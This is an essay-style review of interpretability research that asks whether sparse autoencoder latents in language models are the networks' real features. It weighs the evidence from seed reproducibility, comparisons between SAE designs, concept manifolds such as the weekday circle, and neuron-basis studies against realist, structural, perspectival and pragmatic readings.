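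Each latent then needs a partner. Suppose two tiny dictionaries, A and B, have these similarities:

| | B1 | B2 |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| A2 | 0.85 | 0.10 |

If we pair the most similar latents first, A1 goes with B1 and A2 is left with B2, for a total similarity of 1.0. The Hungarian algorithm finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity, which here is A1 with B2 and A2 with B1, for a total of 1.65. It pairs every latent, even when the two are not very similar, so researchers also need a threshold for what counts as a match.

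Paulo and Belrose run the algorithm once on the encoder's directions and once on the decoder's. They count a latent as shared if it gets the same partner both times and both similarities are at least 0.7.

A similarity of 0.7, an angle of about 46 degrees, is far above chance in a space with hundreds of dimensions, where almost any two random directions are nearly perpendicular. Activations in Pythia 160M, a small open language model, have 768 numbers. If we compare a random direction in that space with 32,768 others, the best match will typically have a similarity of only about 0.15. The null baseline for individual latents is therefore close to zero matches, at least if "chance" means directions spread evenly over the space. Liu's *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning* derives a baseline of this kind and reports scores as multiples of it. On the larger Pythia-410M, the average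 best match between runs reached 4.3 to 4.7 times the random level after enough training.

### How much two runs share

Paulo and Belrose trained two SAEs with 32,768 latents each on one layer of Pythia 160M, using the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. The runs shared 42% of their latents. The similarities fell into two groups, close matches and pairs with little in common. With nine runs, about 35% of the latents in a typical run had no counterpart in the other eight, and this share seemed to be levelling off above zero as runs were added.

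The 30% figure mentioned earlier comes from SAEs with 131,000 latents on Meta's Llama 3 8B. On Pythia, larger dictionaries and more active latents per token both reduced the overlap, while longer training increased it.

The unmatched latents were often easy to interpret. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases. A language model given only this description was 86.5% accurate at telling which texts activated the latent, yet the latent's similarity to its assigned partner in the other run was only 0.10. If the description is right, the second run missed an interpretable pattern.

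Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) are more optimistic in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders*. They measured the average cosine similarity of all the matched decoder directions, ignoring sign. It reached about 0.80 for TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents on Pythia 160M. TopK SAEs allow a fixed number of active latents per token.

This is more compatible with the 42% than it seems. If half the pairs had a similarity of 1.0 and half had 0.6, the average would be 0.80, but only half would pass a threshold of 0.7. Song and colleagues found a similarity below 0.58 for about 17% of their pairs. They also used smaller dictionaries and a different part of the network, and chose the settings that gave the highest consistency.

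The rarest latents had a mean similarity of 0.51 between runs, and the most frequently active had 0.96. Latents with similar directions also tended to have similar meanings. When a language model rated the similarity of matched latents' descriptions from 1 to 10, the pairs with the most similar directions averaged 8.28 and those with the least similar averaged 1.71.

Song and colleagues also built artificial activations from 80 known directions. SAEs with 160 latents matched these directions with a score of 0.95, but matched one another at only 0.77. Because there were twice as many latents as directions, the same direction could be represented well in several ways, and different runs learned different ones. With 800 true directions and only 80 latents, the scores fell to 0.75 for matching the true directions and 0.60 for matching one another.

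In both cases plain realism was true by construction, and the runs still disagreed. Real text contains a few common concepts and many rare ones, so a single dictionary may have too many latents for the common ones and too few for the rare ones. An overlap of 30% or 42% is therefore weaker evidence against plain realism than it first appears, though a realist then has to explain how anyone could tell which latents are the true ones.

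In their 2025 preprint, Song and colleagues respond to the view that features are merely a useful decomposition. They say a decomposition is more useful to science if its parts are stable, which a pragmatist can fully accept.

### Whether better training removes the disagreement

A realist who attributes the differences between runs to the dictionary-learning method can cite several studies where more or better training made the dictionaries more similar. Reconstruction is a poor guide to when training has finished. In *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning*, reconstruction on a small arithmetic network stopped improving after 20 passes through the data, while agreement between runs kept rising for more than 1,000. *Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders* describes runs that seemed to have converged while the similarity of their latents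 was still within 1.5% of the random baseline.

*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on small amounts of data with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. For one design on Google's Gemma-2-2B, the share of latents that met the strict 0.7 criterion rose from 2% at 5 million tokens to 29% at 50 million. Reconstruction was already near the reference level at 5 million tokens. Several tests of usefulness also gave similar results, which fits the pragmatic prediction that different dictionaries can serve the same purpose.

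Those percentages may overstate the agreement between independent runs. In two of Ghosh and colleagues' three example pairs, the latent has the same index in both dictionaries, which suggests that the runs started from the same random numbers. Paulo and Belrose warn of a similar problem with Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs that all began from one seed.

In *Beyond SAEs*, Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) changed the training method. An ordinary encoder estimates every latent's activity in a single step. They instead search for the best combination of latents for each activation, then use the result to improve the dictionary. On artificial data, this recovered the true directions almost perfectly in all 16 settings, including some where ordinary SAEs failed. On real activations from two language models and two image models, the average similarity between runs was 0.84, with reconstruction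 about as good as before.

The average improvement over the best of six rival methods was only 1.9%, but some individual gains were larger. In dictionaries of 12,288 latents for the image model CLIP, about 9,000 recurred reliably, compared with 4,000 for an ordinary SAE. Across the artificial datasets, methods that agreed more between runs also tended to recover the true directions better (correlation 0.90).

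This is the best evidence for the realist's excuse, because a change designed to improve recovery also improved agreement between seeds. It is not decisive, since Choi and colleagues' artificial data had true directions to recover and real activations may not. *Feature Recovery Requires Structured Event Regimes in Sparse Reconstruction* argues that the usual training objective can favour merged, split or seed-dependent latents even with unlimited data, so some of the disagreement may come from the objective rather than from how well training achieves it.

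### Latents that return and latents that do not

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) estimated how reliably each latent reappears across seeds, going beyond comparisons of whole dictionaries. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, using the same billion tokens in the same order each time. Each SAE had 16,384 latents, with 64 active per token.

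For each latent in one run, they counted how many of the other 95 dictionaries had a latent with a decoder similarity to it of at least 0.7. For example, a latent that reappeared in 38 of them has a reappearance rate of 0.4. They call latents with a rate of 0.95 or more stable, and those with 0.05 or less unstable.

About 52% of the latents were stable and 10% unstable, although another table in the paper gives 45% and 8% for the same layer and dictionary size. The remaining 40% or so reappeared in some runs but not others. The average reappearance rate was about 75%, much higher than the 42% on Pythia 160M, partly because Gerasimov and colleagues compared only decoder directions and used a dictionary half the size.

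The proportions also vary widely between networks and layers. In one layer of Gemma-2-2B, 68% of the latents were stable and 0.5% were unstable. In one large dictionary for Pythia 160M, 32% were stable and 47% were unstable.

Unstable latents tended to respond to spelling. A typical one was described as "the substring 'wr' at the start of words", whereas a typical stable latent was active on "so as to" and similar expressions of purpose. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of the descriptions of unstable latents and 11% of the descriptions of stable ones. GPT-5, shown only the descriptions, correctly classified 88 out of 100 latents as stable or unstable.

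The unstable latents also mattered less to the network's performance. Gerasimov and colleagues removed randomly chosen latents and measured how well the SAE still reconstructed the activations and how well GPT-2 predicted the next token from that reconstruction. Because unstable latents are active less often (on 0.18% of tokens, against 0.44%), the researchers removed four unstable latents for every stable one. Both measures still fell far more when they removed the stable latents.

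Training optimises for reconstruction, so it only weakly constrains the direction of a latent that hardly affects reconstruction. This could explain why some latents are unstable across seeds without requiring the stable ones to be uniquely correct. The results fit this explanation as well as they fit a realist one, in which the stable latents are the network's real features and the unstable ones are artefacts.

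The dictionaries became more alike as Gerasimov and colleagues increased the training data from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, but the unstable share levelled off at about 8%.

The rule that keeps most latents inactive made a bigger difference. An L1 penalty adds a term to the SAE's training loss in proportion to the total activity of its latents, while JumpReLU gives each latent its own activation threshold. The table shows results for the same layer of GPT-2. Explained variance measures how well the SAE reconstructs its input, with 1 meaning perfect reconstruction.

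| Type of SAE | Active latents per token | Explained variance | Unstable | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 penalty | 62 | 0.833 | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| TopK | 80 | 0.902 | 11.8% | 49.9% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 0.902 | 3.8% | 60.2% |

With about the same number of active latents, the L1 design had almost no unstable latents but left 16.7% of the variance unexplained, compared with 10.8% for TopK. Greater stability does not always mean worse reconstruction, since JumpReLU reconstructed as well as the last TopK version with a third as many unstable latents. Paulo and Belrose also found more overlap between seeds with L1 training, but Song and colleagues found the reverse, because their L1 dictionaries had many rare and inconsistent latents. I don't see a single difference between the studies that explains these opposite results.

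Gerasimov and colleagues also pooled the latents from many runs, kept the ones that reappeared most often, and briefly trained the resulting dictionary. It reconstructed about as well as an ordinary one, so a stable dictionary can still reconstruct well. However, the training moved some latents towards less reproducible directions, which suggests that those directions help with reconstruction.

### How much overlap chance would give

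The region an unstable latent lies in might reappear under a different seed even if the latent itself does not. To test this, Gerasimov and colleagues first measured the effective rank of each set of latents, roughly the number of dimensions over which their directions spread. It is 3 for directions spread evenly over three axes and close to 1 when nearly all of them lie along one axis. Divided by GPT-2's 768 dimensions, the effective rank was between 0.59 and 0.65 for the unstable latents, depending on the cutoff, and about 0.80 for equally large samples of stable ones.

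They then took the subspace spanned by the main directions of one run's unstable latents and measured how much of a second run's unstable latents lay in it. It captured nearly as much as a subspace built from the second run itself. They concluded that different runs often find the same subspace but different axes within it, which is what the structural reading predicts.

However, large subspaces overlap a great deal by chance. An arrow pointing in a random direction in a room has on average two-thirds of its squared length along the floor, because the floor has two of the room's three dimensions. In general, a subspace with r of a space's d dimensions captures on average r/d of the squared length of an unrelated direction. *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline* (2026) uses the same formula for subspaces of 16 dimensions, which would overlap by only 2% in a 768-dimensional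 space. But the lower estimate of the effective rank, 0.59 of 768, is about 450 dimensions, so chance alone would give an overlap of 59%. At the higher estimate, it would give 65%.

Raw overlaps can therefore be misleading. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports the overlap between runs for one cluster of latents in each of several networks, and the overlap expected by chance. In GPT-2, the cluster had 455 dimensions, almost the same as the lower estimate for the unstable latents. Its overlap was 0.68, compared with 0.59 expected by chance. In Llama-3.1-8B, the overlap was lower, at 0.60, but only 0.31 was expected by chance, so the evidence for a shared subspace was much stronger. These latents were not the unstable ones that Gerasimov and colleagues studied, so the figures only illustrate how much the chance level matters.

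Gerasimov and colleagues compare the overlap with a random baseline in their artificial model but not in GPT-2. GPT-2 also has no sharply bounded subspace to recover. A tenth of 16,384 latents is about 1,600 directions, more than enough to span all 768 dimensions, so runs with different seeds share at most a tendency to favour some dimensions over others.

Another of their results suggests that this tendency is real. They trained a simple classifier to recognise unstable latents in one run from their directions alone, and it worked about equally well on other runs. Its F1 score, which combines the share of unstable latents it finds with the share of its "unstable" labels that are correct, was around 0.7. If a tenth of the latents in the test were unstable, labelling every latent unstable would score only 0.18. The unstable latents of different runs therefore seem to lie in similar regions.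 This might still have a mundane cause, such as every run putting its least important latents where the activations vary least. To support the structural reading, the subspace from one run should capture another run's unstable latents better than equally frequent stable ones.

The artificial model shows that the proposed mechanism can work. Gerasimov and colleagues created 100 true directions in a 32-dimensional space, 80 of them spread over the whole space and 20 crowded into a single plane. Each activation was the sum of eight of these directions. SAEs trained with different seeds recovered the 80 spread-out directions almost perfectly. Latents for the crowded 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time, even though the plane itself was far more consistent across runs than chance would predict.

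The comparison with GPT-2 is loose because a plane takes up a sixteenth of the 32 dimensions, so two random planes would overlap by only 6%. The reappearance rate is also oddly low. Four well-spaced latents would put every direction in a plane within 46 degrees of one of them, so either few latents ended up in the plane or many pointed partly out of it.

A more serious limitation of the model as evidence for the structural reading is that it contained 20 true directions in the plane, which the SAEs failed to find. Gerasimov and colleagues partly recovered these directions by analysing what the SAEs had left unexplained. We should therefore expect a shared subspace with unshared latents if plain realism is true and some of the real features are too crowded for an SAE to separate. Gerasimov and colleagues say that the model does not prove that every unstable latent in a real network arises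 in this way.

### Networks with random weights

Reproducible latents might reflect only the text and the SAE's training rule. To check this, Gerasimov and colleagues repeated the experiment on a GPT-2 with random weights. The share of stable latents fell sharply, and unstable latents dominated across a wide range of similarity thresholds. Since the text, the architecture and the SAE's training rule were the same, the stable latents in the trained network must depend on something the network had learned.

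Plausible descriptions are much weaker evidence. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models of up to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with random weights. A language model described a sample of the latents, then used the descriptions to identify which tokens activated them. In many settings, especially with larger models, it did about as well for the random networks as for the trained ones. Its performance was close to chance only when Heap and colleagues fed the network fresh noise in place of each token.

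A network with random weights still processes the same word consistently, so its latents can track individual words. Heap and colleagues found that latents in the random networks responded to only one or a few tokens at every layer, while those in trained networks responded to a wider range in later layers. The unstable latents in the trained GPT-2 also tended to track spelling, so they may be the part of the dictionary that depends least on what the network learned.

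Partly random dictionaries also do surprisingly well. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that SAEs with partly random directions or activity scored 0.87 for interpretability on real networks, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. In an artificial test, trained SAEs explained 71% of the variance but recovered only 9% of the true features. A latent that recurs across runs has passed a test that most latents from a random network fail. Good reconstruction and a convincing description don't guarantee that a latent will pass it.

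### What a change of seed can show

Two runs with different seeds use the same method, data and dictionary size. The perspectival reading predicts disagreements from a method's assumptions, and changing the seed doesn't change those, so disagreement between the runs is not a difference of perspective. At most, the reading implies that most latents from one run should reappear in another. Most did on GPT-2, where the average reappearance rate was 0.75, but not on Llama 3 8B, where the runs shared 30% of their latents.

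For the perspectival reading, repeating a method with different seeds is useful mainly as a baseline for comparing methods. On Pythia 160M, two runs of one method that differ only in seed share just 42% of their latents, so finding that two different methods share 40% would be poor evidence for this reading.

The results count against the simplest form of plain realism, on which any competent run finds the network's one list of features. I estimate a likelihood ratio of no more than two or three to one in favour of the structural and pragmatic readings, because runs on Song and colleagues' artificial data disagree even when a true list exists. Realists can also point out that better methods increase agreement.

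Agreement between seeds would not establish realism either. Principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which data vary most, returns essentially the same directions every time, yet few people think these are a network's features. L1-trained SAEs could likewise be stable because of the L1 penalty, especially as they leave more of the activations unexplained.

The random-weight control is the most awkward result for instrumentalism. An instrumentalist who thinks that latents only summarise activations has no particular reason to expect half of them to recur across seeds in a trained network and hardly any in a random one. The result is less of a problem for the pragmatic reading, which allows equally useful runs to differ.

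The structural reading predicted that latents would differ across seeds but the same subspaces would reappear. The latents do differ, but the evidence that the subspaces reappear is much weaker than the raw overlap suggests. Even clear evidence of a shared subspace would not show whether it contains privileged directions that SAEs fail to find. Comparing more dictionaries cannot settle this, but steering along different directions in the subspace could.

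## Applying different methods to the same network

The main test of the perspectival reading is to change the method, not just the seed. If that reading is right, we should be able to predict from a method's assumptions which features it will find and which it will miss. Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) made such predictions for several types of SAE in *Projecting Assumptions* and then tested them.

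### The shapes an SAE can detect

Each latent is active in some region of activation space, and the encoder's design limits the shape of that region. In a ReLU SAE, whose function σ sets negative results to zero, the region is everything on one side of a flat boundary, as it is in a JumpReLU SAE. In a TopK SAE, a latent is active only if it is among the k strongest, so its region depends on the other latents and is roughly a wedge of directions fanning out from a centre.

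A latent can isolate a concept only if a region of the right shape contains that concept's activations and no others. Suppose cool, mild and warm weather lie at 1, 2 and 3 along one direction. A ReLU latent that is active above 1.5 responds to mild and warm weather, and one that is active below 2.5 responds to cool and mild weather. No flat boundary isolates mild weather, although the three are quite distinct. A wedge that starts at the origin can't isolate it either, because all three points lie in the same direction.

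TopK should also be at a disadvantage when some concepts take up many more dimensions than others, because its number of active latents is fixed. ReLU and JumpReLU can use more latents for the concepts that take up more dimensions.

Hindupur and colleagues designed a new SAE, SpaDE, to avoid both limitations. Its encoder measures how far an activation is from each of its learned landmarks, then activates the features for the nearest landmarks and sets the rest to zero. With landmarks at 1, 2 and 3, it separates all three kinds of weather.

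| Type of SAE | Where a latent is active | What it should miss |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU, JumpReLU | On one side of a flat boundary | Concepts that no flat boundary separates from the rest |
| TopK | In a wedge of directions | Concepts with more dimensions than k |
| SpaDE | Near a landmark | Concepts that lie too close together |

The first test used artificial clusters of points in a plane. The best ReLU and JumpReLU latents had an F1 score of 1 for a cluster that a straight line could separate from the others, but never scored above 0.5 for a cluster that no straight line could separate. TopK did rather poorly on both, and SpaDE scored 1 on both. The second test used five clusters in a 128-dimensional space, with between 6 and 126 dimensions. TopK explained 80% of a cluster's variance only when k was larger than the cluster's dimension, while the other designs used more latents for clusters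 with more dimensions.

These two results mostly confirm the mathematics of the encoders on data built to expose their limits, and real networks are a harder test. Hindupur and colleagues trained a small language model on an artificial grammar and measured how many dimensions each part of speech took up in its activations. As they had predicted, TopK needed a different k for each part of speech. They also trained SAEs with 200 latents on DINOv2, an image model, using photographs from ten classes. SpaDE's best latents matched the classes most closely, with perfect matches for four of them, including the tench (a fish) and the French horn.

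The evidence about dimensions is fairly good, because the researchers could measure dimensions without an SAE. The evidence about boundaries in real networks is weaker. Hindupur and colleagues took the low ReLU scores as a sign that flat boundaries could not separate some classes, so using the same scores to confirm the prediction would be circular, as with Massimi's electrometer. A simple classifier trained on the class labels would have measured separability independently.

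The pragmatic and structural readings do not predict which concepts a given SAE will miss, so the evidence slightly favours the perspectival reading over both. It does not favour the perspectival reading over a realist view on which instruments have blind spots. Hindupur and colleagues seem to hold that realist view when they attribute the failures to a mismatch with the "true structure of the data".

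### Three ways to represent the days of the week

In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) started with concepts whose shape in the network they could see directly, then examined how different SAEs represented them.

They model an activation as a sum of points on manifolds:

x = m₁ + m₂ + … + mₙ

Each m is a point on a different manifold, and only a few of the network's many manifolds contribute to any one activation. One m might represent the day of the week and another the temperature. If every manifold is a straight ray, the model reduces to the linear representation hypothesis. Bhalla and colleagues use the model to define what it would mean for an SAE to find a manifold, but do not claim that networks satisfy it.

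In layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B, the activations for 420 sentences about days and times form a circle. Temperatures form a line, years a helix and colours a sort of bowl. A single number, the angle, locates a day on the circle, but the circle spans two dimensions.

If the seven days of the week are spaced evenly around a circle of radius 1, about 51 degrees apart, an SAE could reconstruct them well in three ways.

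In *capture*, two latents span the plane, and both are active for every day. A latent's activity cannot be negative, so suppose that the SAE's constant c shifts the circle's centre to (1, 1). The activities of the two latents are then (2, 1) for Monday, about (1.62, 1.78) for Tuesday and about (0.10, 1.43) for Thursday. Neither latent stands for a day. Another pair of axes would work just as well with a suitable shift, as expected on the structural reading.

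In *shattering*, seven latents each respond to a different day of the week, and only one is active at a time. A researcher would probably label them "Monday", "Tuesday" and so on. The labels would be correct but would omit that the days form a circle.

In *dilution*, there might be fifteen latents, with four active on any day. One responds from Monday to Wednesday, another to Tuesday alone and a third to Tuesday and Friday. Neighbouring days share many latents, but no pair of latents is enough to represent the whole circle.

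Good reconstruction ensures capture only under strict conditions. For a circle, Bhalla and colleagues' theorem requires that two latents span its plane, that all pairs of latents in the dictionary have a similarity below 1/3, and that the encoder is ideal. Any three directions in a plane include a pair with a similarity of at least 0.5, ignoring sign, so the theorem no longer applies if the dictionary has a third latent in the circle's plane.

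To see what SAEs do in practice, Bhalla and colleagues built artificial data from 48 manifolds of eight kinds, including circles, spheres, helices and Möbius strips. Each activation was the sum of points on four of them in a 128-dimensional space. They trained TopK SAEs with 512 latents, with between 3 and 25 active at once. When very few latents were active, unrelated manifolds shared them, and when many were active, the SAEs spread each manifold across redundant latents. The SAEs captured the manifolds best with around four active latents, but still only partially, because these manifolds need 2.6 dimensions on average and capturing four of them completely would take about ten active latents.

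### What five kinds of SAE do to one circle

Bhalla and colleagues then trained five types of SAE on Llama 3.1 8B: L1, JumpReLU, TopK, BatchTopK (which fixes the average number of active latents instead of the number for each token) and Matryoshka (which nests smaller dictionaries inside larger ones). The dictionaries had 32,768 or 65,536 latents. For each manifold, they added latents one at a time and measured how well those latents reconstructed it. Reconstruction kept improving well after the number of latents exceeded the manifold's number of dimensions, a sign of dilution. On the manifold of calendar years, many latents tracked the last digit, and so were active once a decade, while others tracked the decade.

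The perspectival reading has its clearest success with the weekday circle. When Bhalla and colleagues coloured each point of the surrounding space by its most active latent, TopK produced wedges and L1 produced straight cuts, as Hindupur and colleagues had derived from the encoders a year earlier. An L1 encoder can produce hardly anything except straight cuts, so the success is less impressive than it looks, but it does show that some differences between dictionaries come from the method and not from the network.

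Bhalla and colleagues also compared the dictionaries with one another using optimal transport, which finds the matching between two collections with the least total mismatch. Agreement was weak when they matched latents by direction, slightly better when they matched them by activity on random text, and strong when they used only the activity on points from a single manifold. They conclude that the SAEs share the geometry that the latents encode together, not the individual latents.

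The earlier invented example had the same pattern, which favoured the structural reading. The real evidence is weaker than in that example, for two reasons.

One limitation is that the SAEs Bhalla and colleagues list differ in type, size and sparsity, but no two differ only in random seed. We therefore cannot tell how much of the disagreement about directions comes from the methods and how much from the seed.

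The strong agreement was also hard to avoid. The test sentences for a manifold vary in little except the chosen concept, so any SAE that reconstructs them well must have latents whose activity follows that concept. Bhalla and colleagues point out that good reconstruction has to preserve the geometry. Random text is a poor baseline because thousands of things vary in it at once. A better test would repeat the comparison on a network with random weights, or with arbitrary dictionaries that reconstruct equally well. If agreement is also strong in those comparisons, the original result favours none of the readings.

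### Putting a diluted manifold back together

If an SAE scatters a circle across many latents, it may still be possible to identify the latents that belong to it. Bhalla and colleagues used the Ising model, which physicists developed to describe magnets. They write s = +1 for an active latent and s = −1 for an inactive one, and fit this formula to the observed patterns of activity:

p(s) ∝ exp(Σ Jᵢⱼ sᵢ sⱼ + Σ hᵢ sᵢ)

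The number hᵢ reflects how often latent i is active overall. The coupling Jᵢⱼ is positive if latents i and j tend to be active together, after accounting for all the other latents, and negative if they tend to exclude each other. Capture gives positive couplings, shattering gives negative ones and dilution gives a mixture. For example, the "Monday" and "Tuesday" latents of a shattered circle are never active together, but their strong negative coupling shows that they are related. The method therefore groups latents by the strength of their coupling and ignores its sign.

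In a small test with three latents from each of three manifolds, the Ising couplings and a simpler measure of how often latents are active together both separated the groups clearly, but the similarity of the latents' directions did not. The seed studies mostly compared directions, so they could have missed latents that have the same role in the same manifold.

The method recovered manifolds for temperature, colour and political bias when it was applied to a whole dictionary. It also found a manifold nobody had looked for that tracks how uncertain a scientific measurement is. Bhalla and colleagues call the procedure a workaround because diluted latents give an unclear signal and the groups can be unreliable.

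### Another perspective, or what the perspectives share?

One answer is that all the methods represent the same structure, the manifold, in different ways. The weekday circle appears in the raw activations without any SAE, and several dictionaries encode it differently. Moving an activation from one day's position to the next also smoothly changes the day the model outputs. A structuralist would expect something to stay the same across methods, and Massimi would call it modally robust.

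The other answer is that looking for manifolds also relies on assumptions. The researchers chose the days of the week, wrote sentences that varied the day, and plotted the few dimensions in which those sentences varied most. Such a procedure is likely to find a simple shape. Bhalla and colleagues admit in a footnote that the word "manifold" is "partly convention" and "partly hope", and that nobody knows whether real activations fit the strict definition.

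Manifolds have the same uniqueness problem that the activation (3, 4, 2) illustrated for directions. If we add every point on one circle to every point on another circle in a separate plane, the sums form a torus, the surface of a ring doughnut. The weekday sentences vary both the day and the time of day. If their activations had this form, we could describe them as two circles, one for the day and one for the time of day, or as one torus for the time of the week. Both descriptions would fit every measurement.

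SpaDE is an example of how much the choice can depend on the method. Bhalla and colleagues prove that when two manifolds contribute to every activation, landmarks on the combined shape cannot lie close to either manifold alone. For example, a landmark could represent "Tuesday afternoon" but not "Tuesday" by itself. SpaDE did best in Hindupur and colleagues' experiments, but those used only concepts that exclude one another. Given its assumptions, we should expect SpaDE to do much worse when concepts combine.

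Each of the two answers is right about a different claim. The distances among the weekday activations do not depend on any SAE, which supports the structural reading. But the division of the activations into separate manifolds seems to depend on the method and the choice of sentences, so a list of manifolds would have the same problem as the realist's list of features.

### One mechanism described twice

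In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) used both kinds of description to study how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku breaks lines. In text with a fixed width of 80 characters, a line with 72 characters has room for 8 more, so a nine-letter word must go on the next line. The model receives tokens rather than individual characters, so it has to keep count. The researchers found that the model represents the count on a curved manifold, and that families of sparse features divide the curve into stretches. They compare these features to place cells, brain cells that are each active when an animal is in a particular place.

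The model adds up token lengths to find its position on the curve. Attention heads, which carry information between tokens, then "twist" the manifolds to estimate the distance to the end of the line. Finally, the model arranges its estimates at right angles, so that a straight boundary separates the cases where it should break the line from those where it should not. Gurnee and colleagues tested this account with interventions. They also found character sequences that disrupt the count, which they call "visual illusions".

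The two descriptions largely translate into each other. The active features show which stretch of the curve the count has reached, and a position on the curve determines which features should be active. By Votsis's standard, they are not rivals, but the curve is more convenient for describing twisting, which is a single operation on the curve and a long list of separate changes in terms of features.

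For perspectivists, this is a rare case in which partial views combine into one picture, unlike the models of the atomic nucleus that Morrison cites. A realist can equally say that the researchers found one mechanism and described it in two ways. The case is also favourable because character counts, unlike most concepts, have a natural order.

### Reading the network's own neurons

SAEs are one of several alternatives to directions picked by hand. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) divides methods for recovering features into four families: those that train a classifier for a concept named in advance, those that learn a sparse dictionary, those that train a substitute for part of the network, and those that break up the network's weights. All four add something to the network or rearrange it, whereas a neuron is one of the network's own units. Neurons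 sit in the part of each layer called the MLP. Each one computes a single number, multiplies a fixed direction by it, and adds the result to the running total that passes from layer to layer.

Neurons are also an exception to the idea that axes are a convention. Suppose two neurons have the values 3 and −1, and the network sets negative values to zero. The result is (3, 0). If we instead rotate the axes by 45 degrees, set negative values to zero and rotate back, the result is (1, 1). Because the computation depends on the neuron axes, the strict structural reading is wrong about these layers, whether or not the neurons mean anything to people. It may still be right about the running total, where no such function acts on each number separately.

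Researchers turned from neurons to SAEs largely because many neurons respond to several unrelated things. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), Cammarata argues that they misread the evidence. In a preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata treated each neuron's positive and negative values separately. Roughly 90% of these halves had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% remained unexplained. In 2023, a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI had found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

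The new figures depend on what counts as one job. Cammarata describes a neuron that first detected "iy", then "diy" and eventually "do it yourself". Someone who knows this history will probably count one job, while someone who sees only the final list of inputs may count two. Cammarata accepts that the exact percentage depends on such choices and cares more about why things share a neuron.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what neurons add to the output as well as what activates them. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B is active in passages about two seemingly unrelated subjects, the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases, the neuron makes the word "John" more likely, but an automatic description of its inputs does not mention John. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed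 two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

The same neuron can therefore look muddled under one method and clear under another because the methods measure different things. This fits the perspectival prediction. But a neuron's inputs and output are both real, so a realist can accept both results as descriptions of different aspects of it.

### How strong the case for neurons is

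In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many subnetworks, or experts. Setting the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations to zero raised the model's prediction loss by only 2.9%. A second model, given written descriptions of the neurons, could tell passages that activated a neuron from random text with 95% accuracy.

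That accuracy needs to be compared with results from a network with random weights. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) warn in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that many interpretability methods produce plausible explanations even for such networks, as Heap and colleagues found for SAEs. The small effect of removing weak activations is harder to dismiss, because it was measured by the network's performance rather than by the quality of a description.

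inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated the removal test on 23 open models, allowing the same 2.9% rise in loss. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons that a model needed for each token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. The number of neurons it needed rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. A larger model therefore uses a smaller fraction of its neurons, but a person trying to follow its computation has far more of them to read.

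It is also unclear how far the results generalise. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, asks whether the neurons would look as tidy on nonsense, malicious prompts or patterns that a model must learn from the prompt. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* reports that in AlexNet, an older image network, neurons gave less complete and less understandable explanations than principal components. Cammarata attributes the untidiness of another early image network to flaws in its architecture, and similar flaws may explain the AlexNet result.

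### If neurons and latents pick out the same things

Neuron methods and SAEs make very different assumptions. An SAE can use any directions that give a sparse reconstruction, while neuron methods are limited to the neurons' own directions, which were fixed when the network was trained. If the two still found the same features, matched one to one, that would be evidence against all three middle positions.

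- The perspectival reading would lose the most, at least in Giere's version, because a large change in assumptions would have made little difference. Massimi could treat the agreement as a sign of robustness, but her position would then be hard to distinguish from realism.
- The structural reading would have to explain why two methods settled on the same individual directions, when it holds that many others would do equally well.
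- The pragmatic reading could say that both methods serve the same purpose. That would not explain why they found the same features, unless only one set of features served it well.

A good match between the features found by different methods would support plain realism most, since plain realism predicts one. The match would also have to be specific. Two methods may each produce a latent or neuron labelled "car", but the two may still differ in when they are active and what they do.

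In the closest existing comparison, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that neurons give as sparse a basis as SAEs for tracing circuits, the chains of components behind a particular behaviour. The two methods could be equally sparse and still find different units.

A one-to-one match between neurons and latents looks unlikely. The 286,000 neurons that the largest Gemma 3 model needs for a token come to about 4,600 in each of its 62 layers, whereas Bhalla and colleagues' SAEs had target sparsities of 64 to 256 active latents per token. The comparison is rough because the networks differ and the SAEs leave some of the activations unexplained, but a gap this large suggests that one latent often summarises the combined contribution of many neurons.

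That outcome would be more favourable to the middle positions. Neurons would be real parts of the computation, while latents would be one of several ways to describe their joint effect. The choice between them could then depend on the task. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, found that neurons steer a model about as well as trained methods do, but usually detect harmful text less well than trained classifiers. Dan Balsam of the interpretability company Goodfire, in The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*, likewise predicts "a suite of microscopes" for different parts of a network rather than a single best tool.

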